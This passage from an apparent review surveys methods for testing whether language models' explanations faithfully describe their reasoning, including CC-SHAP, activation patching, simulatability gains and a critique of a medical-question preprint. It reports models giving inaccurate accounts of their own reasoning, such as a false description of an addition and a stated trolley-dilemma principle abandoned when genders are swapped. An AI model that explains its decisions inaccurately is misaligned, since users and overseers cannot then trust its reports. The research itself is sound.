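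| What the experimenter does | The model passes if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Suggests an answer | The answer stays the same, or the chain of thought mentions the suggestion | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cuts the chain of thought short | The answer changes | 53 | 27 | 0 |
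| Replaces the chain of thought with dots | The answer changes | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adds a mistake to the chain of thought | The answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Rewords the start of the chain of thought | The answer stays the same | 47 | 71 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B is almost never faithful by one test and faithful about two-thirds of the time by another. The chat version does worse than the original on four tests and better on two. Results from GPT-2, a much weaker model, show how tests can disagree like this. Its answers did not change in response to the suggestions or to changes in the chain of thought, so it got the maximum score on tests where the faithful response was to keep the same answer and zero on those where it was to change it.

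Some disagreement between the tests is expected, since the first examines post-hoc rationales and the others examine chains of thought. The models were also poor at the task. Llama 2 7B got 23% of the answers right without a chain of thought and 32% with one, while guessing would give 33%. It is hard to say what a faithful explanation of a near-random answer would look like. But if the tests measured faithfulness itself, they should not reverse the ranking of two models as often as they do.

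### Comparing what the answer and the rationale depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. It extends SHAP, which measures the influence of each part of an input by its Shapley value.

The program first hides various subsets of the input tokens and records how probable the model's answer is each time. The Shapley value φⱼ of token j is the average change in that probability when the token is added, over every order in which the tokens could be added. An input of p tokens has 2ᵖ subsets, far too many to try, so the program samples 2p + 1 of them. It then turns the values into ratios, so that tokens that make the answer less likely keep a negative sign:

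rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

It does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results, which gives each input token one ratio for the answer, aⱼ, and one for the explanation, eⱼ. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σⱼ aⱼ² × √Σⱼ eⱼ²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same proportions.

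We can apply CC-SHAP to the invented lenders by treating debt, missed payments and postcode as three tokens. For Lender R, adding the debt raises the probability of rejection from 0 to 1 if the missed payments are still hidden, and changes nothing if they are already visible. The average is 0.5, and it is the same for the missed payments, so the ratios for the decision are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If a rationale that cites debt depends only on the debt, its ratios are (1, 0, 0), and the score is 0.71. Lender H's decision has ratios of (0, 0, 1) and its rationale (1, 0, 0), so it scores 0. CC-SHAP therefore ranks the lenders correctly, which repeat consistency did not, but R still scores below 1 because its rationale gives only one of the two true reasons.

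The real models scored close to zero. On e-SNLI, their averages for post-hoc rationales ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Parcalabescu and Frank also repeated the tests three times on seven models. Results from the older tests varied considerably between runs because the models wrote different explanations. CC-SHAP scores hardly changed, because the explanations still depended on nearly the same parts of the question. A model's explanations can therefore vary in wording without varying much in what they depend on.

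An explanation can draw on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe how the model used them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, both its answer and its false account of carrying the 1 must have depended heavily on those two numbers, so an explanation like that could get a high CC-SHAP score. Parcalabescu and Frank class CC-SHAP as another test of self-consistency, not of faithfulness.

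### Intervening inside the model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object that hiding random words produces garbled text unlike the model's usual input, so the model's responses may reveal little about how it handles ordinary questions. They replace Shapley values with activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another.

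Suppose that in the clean run, a lending model gives rejection a probability of 0.90 for an application with high debt. In the corrupted run, the application lists low debt instead, and the probability falls to 0.20. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run but replaces the model's internal state at one word and one layer with the state saved from the clean run. If the probability of rejection rises to 0.55, that state has an indirect effect of 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. It carries some of the information about debt that leads to rejection.

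*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a version that divides the effect by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With these numbers it would give 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.5. This ratio is also called "faithfulness", but it measures how much of the model's behaviour the chosen components restore and doesn't require a rationale.

Yeo and colleagues patch every layer at every word from the edited words onwards. This gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the two grids. They tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 on three benchmarks. Average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, and models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than models without that training.

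A check on one small Gemma model used pairs of statements that differed in only a few words, where the change reversed the right answer. Activation patching gave the changed words more weight than the others in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP did so in only 12% of cases for the altered statements. This gap is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because patching works by swapping exactly those words and then restoring their internal states, so it should be expected to rate them as important.

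Patching establishes that an internal state affects an output, which no comparison of texts can do, but it doesn't establish that a rationale is true, because an investigator still has to decide which effects to look for and how similar two grids should be. The investigator makes the first decision by choosing the corrupted prompt. For example, changing high debt to low debt shows where the model carries information about debt, but not about postcodes. An investigator who doesn't suspect the postcode will miss its effect, for the same reason as in the paired experiments on hiring and lending.

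Yeo and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously defined how finely the grids should match, and their own results depend heavily on the choice. For the largest Gemma model without instruction training, on a benchmark about statements that defy common sense, the score is 0.39 with the full grids, 0.51 when the effects are added up over layers so that only the words have to match, and 0.23 when they are added up over words so that only the layers have to match. The gap between Causal Faithfulness and CC-SHAP can be even larger. On the same benchmark, the smallest model without instruction training scores 0.82 by CC-SHAP and −0.06 by Causal Faithfulness.

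One of their examples is the question of what kind of parents make the happiest child. Two instruction-trained models both choose "loving couple" and give almost the same reason, that such a couple provides support and nurture. The 9-billion-parameter model scores 0.72 and the 27-billion-parameter model scores 0.56. Without instruction training, the larger model scores 0.70 with a muddled explanation that a loving couple "best describes parents". The muddled explanation may be the more faithful one, but the score is the only evidence for that.

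A faithful rationale may not need a similar grid. A bookkeeper can accurately write down how she reached a total without adding up the figures again. Similarly, a model could store a record of its decision and later report it accurately using quite different parts of the network. Parcalabescu and Frank say that, even with a view of the model's inner workings, it is unclear how much the processes of deciding and explaining can differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

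A more promising use of patching is to trace how the decision leads to the report. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a simpler self-report, a model's stated confidence in its answer. The experiment disrupted the answer inside Gemma 3 27B, which changed the reported confidence, and then restored one token position at a time. Restoring one position recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring another recovered nearly all of it, but restoring the position next to the first had almost no effect. An equivalent experiment for rationales would show that the state that led to a rejection also led the model to write "debt". This is harder because a reason is free text, with no single number to recover.

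### Testing whether a rationale helps with prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful rationale should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. It sets aside what happens inside the model, including whether the rationale contributed to the answer. In an online summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that this is the right choice, because they expect better models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

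The researchers turned records about patients, employees, bank customers and others into yes-or-no questions. A model answers one and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess how the first will answer a counterfactual, which here is another real record that differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

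NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means they removed a third of its errors. A score of zero means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. Averaged over five predictors, NSG was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Results varied widely by subject, with explanations of diabetes predictions removing 42.8% of errors on average and explanations of moral dilemmas only 6.0%.

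The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. This happened about 15% of the time for the weakest models and roughly 6% to 9% of the time for the large commercial ones.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle should have led it to go straight again, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so a reversal could be due to chance, but that is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction.

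When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that misleading explanations mostly hide social bias. The researchers think models have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task.

### A true reason can still mislead a predictor

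Suppose a predictor reads that Lender R rejected an applicant because of high debt, and must then guess R's decision on an applicant with the same missed payments but little debt. The predictor would naturally guess approval, but R rejects anyone with missed payments. If all five predictors made this mistake, R's rationale would count as highly misleading even though it is true. NSG therefore penalises rationales for being incomplete as well as for being false, which may be what a user wants but isn't quite what "faithful" means.

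The result also depends on which model does the predicting. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to help predict it. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones got worse because the explanations' confident, specific claims about altered prompts were often false.

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model sometimes changes its answer at random. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates the effect of this randomness using a hypothetical predictor that always guesses a model's most common answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains about 22 of the 64 points by which Qwen3-32B falls short of a perfect score, and 9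 of Gemma's 65. The rest comes from unfaithful rationales, incomplete rationales, and the predictors' mistakes, which the study doesn't separate.

### Another model's explanation works almost as well

The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had not read the file, yet their explanations matched the ones people gave for their own judgements. The equivalent check for language models is to replace a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The table compares the resulting NSG scores for the three strongest models in each family.

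| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |

So most of the predictive value comes from plausible reasons that any capable model would give for the answer. Those reasons may well be true. Models that learned from similar text might all give a patient's age the same weight, in which case one model's explanation will also fit another. But a high NSG can't show that a model has described its own reasoning when another model's explanation would have scored nearly as high.

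Models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in every family, which was too consistent to be chance. The advantage is small in practice. If a predictor were right 70% of the time without any explanation, 4.3 points of NSG would mean about 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from models consulting their own reasoning text. However, the Gemma models, which write no reasoning text, also had an advantage, although it was the smallest of the five. In their summary, Mayne and colleagues also suggest that models may simply learn some facts about their own habits during training.

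Similarity between models could also explain the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. Every substitute explanation in the comparison came from a different model family, so the model's own explanation also came from the most similar source. Explanations from a closely related model would have been a stricter control.

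### Mixed evidence that models know themselves

If a model has information about its own workings that outsiders can't get from its behaviour, its rationales deserve at least some weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the claim that models have such information the privileged access hypothesis, and finds mixed evidence for it. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them. If that model has privileged access, it should learn to predict itself better than the other model can predict it.

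Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on behaviour they had found in ordinary use. An AI agent searched a model's responses for something odd, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

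Larger models also mispredict their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved correctly. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini's in all 10. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models predicted that it wouldn't.

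One example from Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that a model may predict its own behavior from what people usually do. The model estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would use Python's built-in max() function, reasoning that most programmers would use it there. Only one of its five solutions did. Five samples are too few for a precise rate, but the reasoning closely resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who reported what would normally influence a person. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which makes a wider comparison, similarly describes models' statements about themselves as generic.

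Some evidence points the other way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to predict the results of activation patching on Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B itself predicted them best. This task is closer to the question of faithfulness than predicting answers, because the model has to predict the effect of a change to its own internal state. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses the fact that training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, while the labels it learns from stay the same. The model's explanations matched its new behaviour more closely than they matched the outdated labels, which is hard to account for if it had only memorised the labels.

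Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access alone doesn't show introspection, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. They also re-examine two well-known kinds of experiment. In one, models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better, so success doesn't show even privileged access. In the other, models seem to detect when researchers have tampered with their internal states. This requires privileged access, but a model could succeed just by registering that something was unusual. When Singh and colleagues added trials with a manipulative prompt and no tampering, four open models often reported tampering anyway.

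A rationale can be faithful without introspection in this strong sense, because it only has to be accurate. A model that had learned from its training that it tends to reject people with high debt could report this correctly without inspecting anything. Weak evidence for introspection therefore doesn't show that rationales are false, but it does remove one argument for believing untested ones.

### Training a model to pass the test

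If researchers can measure whether a rationale mentions what changed a decision, they can also reward the model for mentioning it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or phrase into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When "secretly" is added, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If the word had made no difference, the explanation should leave it out.

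One test scores a model by the correlation between whether an insertion changed its answer and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. A model can't score well by mentioning every insertion or none, since neither distinguishes the insertions that changed its answer from those that didn't.

Cheah and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict which insertions would change their answers. The correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention those insertions when explaining their decisions. A model can therefore learn what influences its answers and still omit it from its rationale. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate mentions changed the explanations, which scored up to 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and up to 0.691 on new kinds.

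The improvement transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Training on random words gave Llama some ability to disclose the effect of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions didn't help it disclose the effect of random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who trained a model this way and then tested it with the same kind of edit would get a good result that might not hold for names or postcodes. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they use observable influence as a stand-in for the model's internal computation, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies to the training as much as to the test.

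### Judging rationales by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that editing a language model's input can establish whether its rationale is faithful. A model may still predict that a review is positive after the experimenter removes every positive word, because it relies on what it learned in training. Deleting words can also make a model refuse to answer, and text rewritten by another model may contain patterns that affect the result. They propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by whether these help people make better decisions, a quality they call actionability.

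In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor can check each point against the patient's records and judge the explanation as an argument, so it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the model would have decided. Researchers could measure the benefit by comparing doctors' accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations.

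A rejected loan applicant is in a different position. "Your debt is too high" is useful only if paying off the debt would help, and checking that the debt exists doesn't show whether it would. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement. The most useful test for the applicant would be to resubmit the application with the debt removed, which is a test of behavioural consistency.

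### What developers report

Anthropic used to test its models with planted hints, as in the exam experiments. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably, and the company dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A hint that doesn't change the answer can't show whether the model would have reported following it. In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still changed some of GPT-5.2's answers, however, in the experiments described earlier.

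Anthropic has used interpretability tools on some related questions. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work there, describe its use of these tools in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, to look for things a model doesn't put into words, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. No one knows the right answer in these cases, and the cards are mostly noncommittal about how far to trust the tools.

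Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, using prompt edits whose effects they already knew from running the edited prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether each edit would change another model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with a tool's help. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the cases where an edit had changed the behaviour included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour.

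The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. In those cases, the hidden concept stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. An ordinary cause is harder to spot because it is in the prompt with everything else. The experiment also did not allow the tools to change anything inside the model, so its result isn't evidence against activation patching.

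## What happens when consistency and faithfulness are measured together

Measuring both properties on the same decisions is the obvious way to find out whether consistent rationales are more faithful, but only a handful of studies seem to have done this, and their results conflict. The most direct attempt is Bolla and colleagues' September 2026 preprint on medical questions. It reports that models are less faithful when they are more consistent, but most of that result may come from how the study measures faithfulness.

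### Six models and 150 medical questions

Each question describes a patient and offers five possible answers. The models had to reason step by step, list three to five key clinical concepts, choose an answer and state their confidence. Accuracy ranged from 55% for OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, to 87% for Google's MedGemma.

Bolla and colleagues ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, compared the rationales, and deleted the cited concepts one at a time. Their Explanation Stability Index measures how similar the reasoning is across runs, and their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also record answer consistency, the share of runs that give the same answer.

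Deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Across all 900 model-question pairs, answer consistency correlated at −0.466 with the faithfulness score, and the correlation was negative for every model. When MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs, its faithfulness score averaged 0.043. Right answers also scored lower on faithfulness than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398). According to the preprint, a model that always gives the same answer may have "a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning".

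The correlation of −0.466 is about answers, not rationales, and a model can choose option A ten times while giving a different reason each time. The preprint reports no such correlation for rationales, but its averages for each model allow a rough comparison. The last column shows the share of rewordings that changed the answer.

| Model | Similarity of reasoning | Overlap of cited concepts | Answer consistency | Faithfulness score | Answer changed by rewording |
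|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Models whose reasoning reads more alike from run to run tend to have lower faithfulness scores. The rank correlation, which compares the models' order and ignores the size of the gaps, is −0.81. With only six models, it would have to reach about −0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

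Overlap of cited concepts, by contrast, has a rank correlation with faithfulness of −0.06, which is practically zero. How consistent the models appear also depends on the measure. GPT-4o-mini's passages of reasoning are very similar, at 0.89, but its lists of concepts have an overlap of only 0.13. Two lists of five that share one concept have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so even the most consistent model usually repeats only about one concept.

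The measured similarity of reasoning is probably too high, since all ten passages describe the same patient. The measured overlap may be too low, because the preprint doesn't explain when two phrases count as the same concept. If the wording must be identical, "cleft palate" and "palatal cleft" count as a disagreement.

This also weakens the preprint's finding about agreement between models. Different models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8% on average. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models can agree on an answer without sharing the reasoning. But the concepts cited in two runs of the same model overlap by about 7% on average, so by this measure, two runs of one model share no more reasoning than two different models do.

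### An answer can change when nothing has been removed

The faithfulness score compares a model's first answer with its answer after each deletion. The preprint doesn't give the temperature for these later queries. If it was 0.7 again, some answers would have changed by chance.

Suppose a model chooses A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. Two runs of the same question then give different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The model would get an average faithfulness score of 0.42 even if the program deleted nothing, while a model that always chose A would get zero. Chance alone could therefore produce a negative correlation between answer consistency and the faithfulness score.

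The table gives an idea of how large this effect could be. OpenBioLLM gives its most common answer in 73% of runs on average, so at least 27% of fresh runs should differ from the first answer. Its faithfulness score is 28%, so chance could account for nearly all of it. For MedGemma, chance would account for at least 4 of the 23 points. Averaged over the six models, chance would account for at least 12 of the 25 points.

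Subtracting this minimum from each model's score weakens the rank correlation between similar reasoning and faithfulness from −0.81 to −0.14. Both figures are imprecise with only six models, but the correction removes most of the correlation.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove almost all sampling noise, but if a model's top answers are almost equally probable, any edit might still change which one it gives. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough. They argue that researchers should measure this sensitivity separately and not treat a single run as definitive evidence.

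Bolla and colleagues also ran a test that can serve as a rough control. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. These rewordings changed the answer about 22% of the time on average, almost as often as deleting a cited concept did. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer more often than deletion did, by margins that ranged from slight to large.

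Rewording a whole question is a bigger edit than deleting a phrase, and GPT-4o-mini did not always keep the details. In one example, it replaced "micrognathia, cleft palate" with "distinct facial features". The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it suggests that many of the changes attributed to a missing concept would have happened after any edit.

The preprint's worked example, a newborn with several abnormalities, has a related problem. Three concepts count as causal: the cardiac anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Only the cardiac anomalies are a finding in the case as the preprint quotes it. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome as the diagnosis, so there should have been nothing to delete, yet the answer changed.

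Hypoparathyroidism appears only in the answer options, as "Low PTH" (a low level of parathyroid hormone), which was the model's answer. If the program deleted that option, the model had to choose another, so the change would not show why it chose the first. The score is 0.33 instead of 0.60 with only the three concepts that describe the mother or baby. The preprint shortens the case, so the full text may mention hypoparathyroidism elsewhere, but an exam question is unlikely to name the diagnosis it is testing.

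### Spare clues make true reasons look false

Exam questions often include several signs of the same disease. A model might diagnose a disease whenever a patient has at least three of its five typical signs. If a patient has all five and the model cites them all, deleting any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stays the same and the faithfulness score is 0. If a patient has exactly three and the model cites them all, deleting any one changes the diagnosis, so the score is 1. The model follows the same rule and reports it equally well in both cases.

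Overdetermined decisions pose this problem for any test that removes one fact at a time. It probably affects easy questions most, since they are likely to contain more spare clues. Models also answer easy questions correctly and consistently, so spare clues alone could explain why correct answers and consistent answers have low faithfulness scores.

The results by difficulty fit this explanation. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and the other models showed the same trend. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts when a question is easy, but their test can't distinguish a shortcut from a well-supported diagnosis. They note that the hard group had only 23 questions.

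Noise raises the faithfulness score when answers are unstable, and spare clues lower it when answers are stable, so both bias the result in the same direction. The similarity of the reasoning, by contrast, changed little as the questions got harder, which is another reason not to apply the finding about answers to rationales.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a concept can leave redundant clues in place, make the text less coherent, or fail to remove what the model already knows. The score may therefore be too high or too low. They recommend that future work delete several concepts together. They don't discuss chance changes in the answer.

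Some of the preprint's figures also conflict. The headline faithfulness score is 23.3%, but the averages for the six models give 25%, as do the separate figures for right and wrong answers. DeepSeek's reasoning similarity is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. The preprint describes MiniMax's answers as the most consistent, although MedGemma's are more consistent. These conflicts don't reverse any findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

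Even when a model gives the same answer every time, deleting one of the reasons it cites usually leaves the answer unchanged. This is a good reason not to treat a stable answer as proof of a faithful rationale, but it isn't evidence that stability makes a rationale less faithful.

### Two studies point the other way

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that more consistent explanations were more faithful. They took 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths problems and two of common-sense questions. To measure consistency, they reworded each question ten ways, and separately sampled five explanations at temperature 1.0. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for the comparison with faithfulness.

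In one version of the experiment, the model listed the words that mattered most to its answer. Tanneru and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms and checked whether the new list contained the synonyms in the same positions. They counted matching positions as faithfulness, and faithfulness by this measure rose with consistency across the five datasets.

But this test only compares explanations with each other, without checking them against the decision. Lender H's model, which decides on postcode but always cites debt, would pass easily. If "debt" were replaced with "liabilities" in the application, the model would cite liabilities. A model that produces the same list every time will tend to do well on both measures, so the correlation may only be between two measures of consistency.

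The other version used chains of thought and tested faithfulness with the better method, cutting each chain short to see whether the answer changed. Consistency was associated with faithfulness on four of the five datasets.

The evidence is still limited, because the paper plots only one average per dataset and gives no correlation coefficient. The datasets also differ in ways that could affect both measures. The common-sense questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses after seeing half its reasoning will often match its original answer, which is much less likely on a maths problem.

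*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* avoids some of these problems. The researchers used ten datasets to measure how consistently three models ranked the features behind their decisions across three kinds of prompt. To measure faithfulness, they removed the top 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

Removing features together makes spare clues less of a problem. The researchers also limited noise by setting the temperature to zero and repeating everything five times. ChatGPT-5's rankings were both the most consistent and the most faithful. This supports a positive link between consistency and faithfulness, but the study tested only three models, and ChatGPT-5 may simply be better at following the instructions.

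Besides ranking the features, ChatGPT-5 proposed a change to the records that would reverse its decision. When it worked with individual words, only 1% to 2% of the words it proposed to change were among those it had ranked as most important. Comparing its rankings across prompts would miss this conflict, because the rankings can agree fairly well with each other and still not match the changes it proposes.

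Stated confidence is sometimes used in place of consistency because it doesn't require repeated samples. In preliminary experiments, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations were more useful for predicting a model's behaviour when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. Stated confidence in the explanation itself looks less useful. It averaged 94% in the study by Tanneru and colleagues, which leaves little room to separate good explanations from bad ones.

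### Self-reports that change when the task does not

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, uses a failure of consistency as evidence of unfaithfulness rather than measuring consistency and faithfulness separately. Szeider reasons that a faithful report should stay the same if only the surrounding language changes. The reports in this experiment describe a model's supposed state, such as "frustrated", rather than its reasons for a decision.

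Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they briefly described their state and rated how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state", which had no effect on the task. No model succeeded in any of the 200 runs.

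After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect on every model.

| Model | Change after "reset" tool | Change after neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The neutral tool matters because the models chose when to use each tool. If they used the reset after an unusually high rating, the next rating would probably be lower even without it. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant, so the claim that all four models failed is a little too strong.

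Szeider then tested the tool's description separately from the message it returned. The soothing description alone lowered the ratings by about as much as the description and message together. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on the task did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Given this instruction, Claude never used the tool.

As in the medical study, the result depends on what one compares. The numerical ratings fell, but the written descriptions did not change significantly, with positive descriptions rising only from 34.5% to 39.4%. Measuring consistency from the descriptions alone would have shown little inconsistency.

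Szeider gives two interpretations. The models may have written what the description led them to expect, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the reports were accurate. Either way, the ratings don't reliably show how the task is going. A model that gave a rating of 4 every time would pass the test, so passing it doesn't establish faithfulness.

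The same design could work for rationales. A researcher could add a sentence to a loan application that makes debt sound important but doesn't change the decision. If the model then cites debt more often, its rationales depend on the wording rather than on whatever produced the decision.

### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would use models whose real reasons are known. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes training models to give particular weights to different attributes when they make choices, then asking them to report those weights. The models reported them accurately, and further training improved their reports. This method provides a correct answer against which to check a rationale, although reporting weights on request is different from giving a reason for one decision.

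Researchers could train copies of one model to follow different lending rules. One copy might reject applicants for high debt, another for high debt or missed payments, and a third for their postcode. The training data should contain only applications and verdicts, so that it doesn't teach the model what reason to give. The researchers would then test each copy on every combination of facts to check that it had learned the intended rule.

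Some of the rules should be ones that nobody would guess. If every copy based its decisions on debt, a model that always cited debt would look faithful by chance. A model trained to reject applicants whose surnames begin with certain letters can't produce the right reason from general knowledge about lending.

Each copy would decide each application 20 times and give a rationale every time. The researchers should match the reasons against a fixed list, so that "debt" and "money owed" count as the same reason. They would then run altered versions of each application, also 20 times each.

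| Version of the application | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, in a second set of runs | How much the decisions vary by chance |
| An irrelevant sentence deleted | The effect of making any edit |
| All the cited facts removed together | Whether the decision depends on the cited facts, even if some are redundant |
| One cited fact kept and everything else made favourable | Whether that fact is sufficient |

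Testing the original and these four versions with four rules and 200 applications would require 80,000 short replies, which is feasible for a small open model.

For the same reason as in the hiring and lending experiments, the researchers should compare how often the model rejects each version of the application rather than count changes between single runs. Suppose a model rejects the original in 70% of runs and the version without the debt in 30%. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of that 40-point difference is about 14 points, so the test could detect large effects on a single applicant but would need many applicants to detect small ones.

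Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested joint removal in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They asked open models to score the quality of teachers' feedback in lesson transcripts and to choose the ten sentences that mattered most. They then deleted those sentences one by one, without restoring any, and had the models score the transcript again after each deletion. They used deterministic decoding, as at temperature zero, to avoid sampling noise. Deleting the chosen sentences had only a limited and inconsistent effect on the scores.

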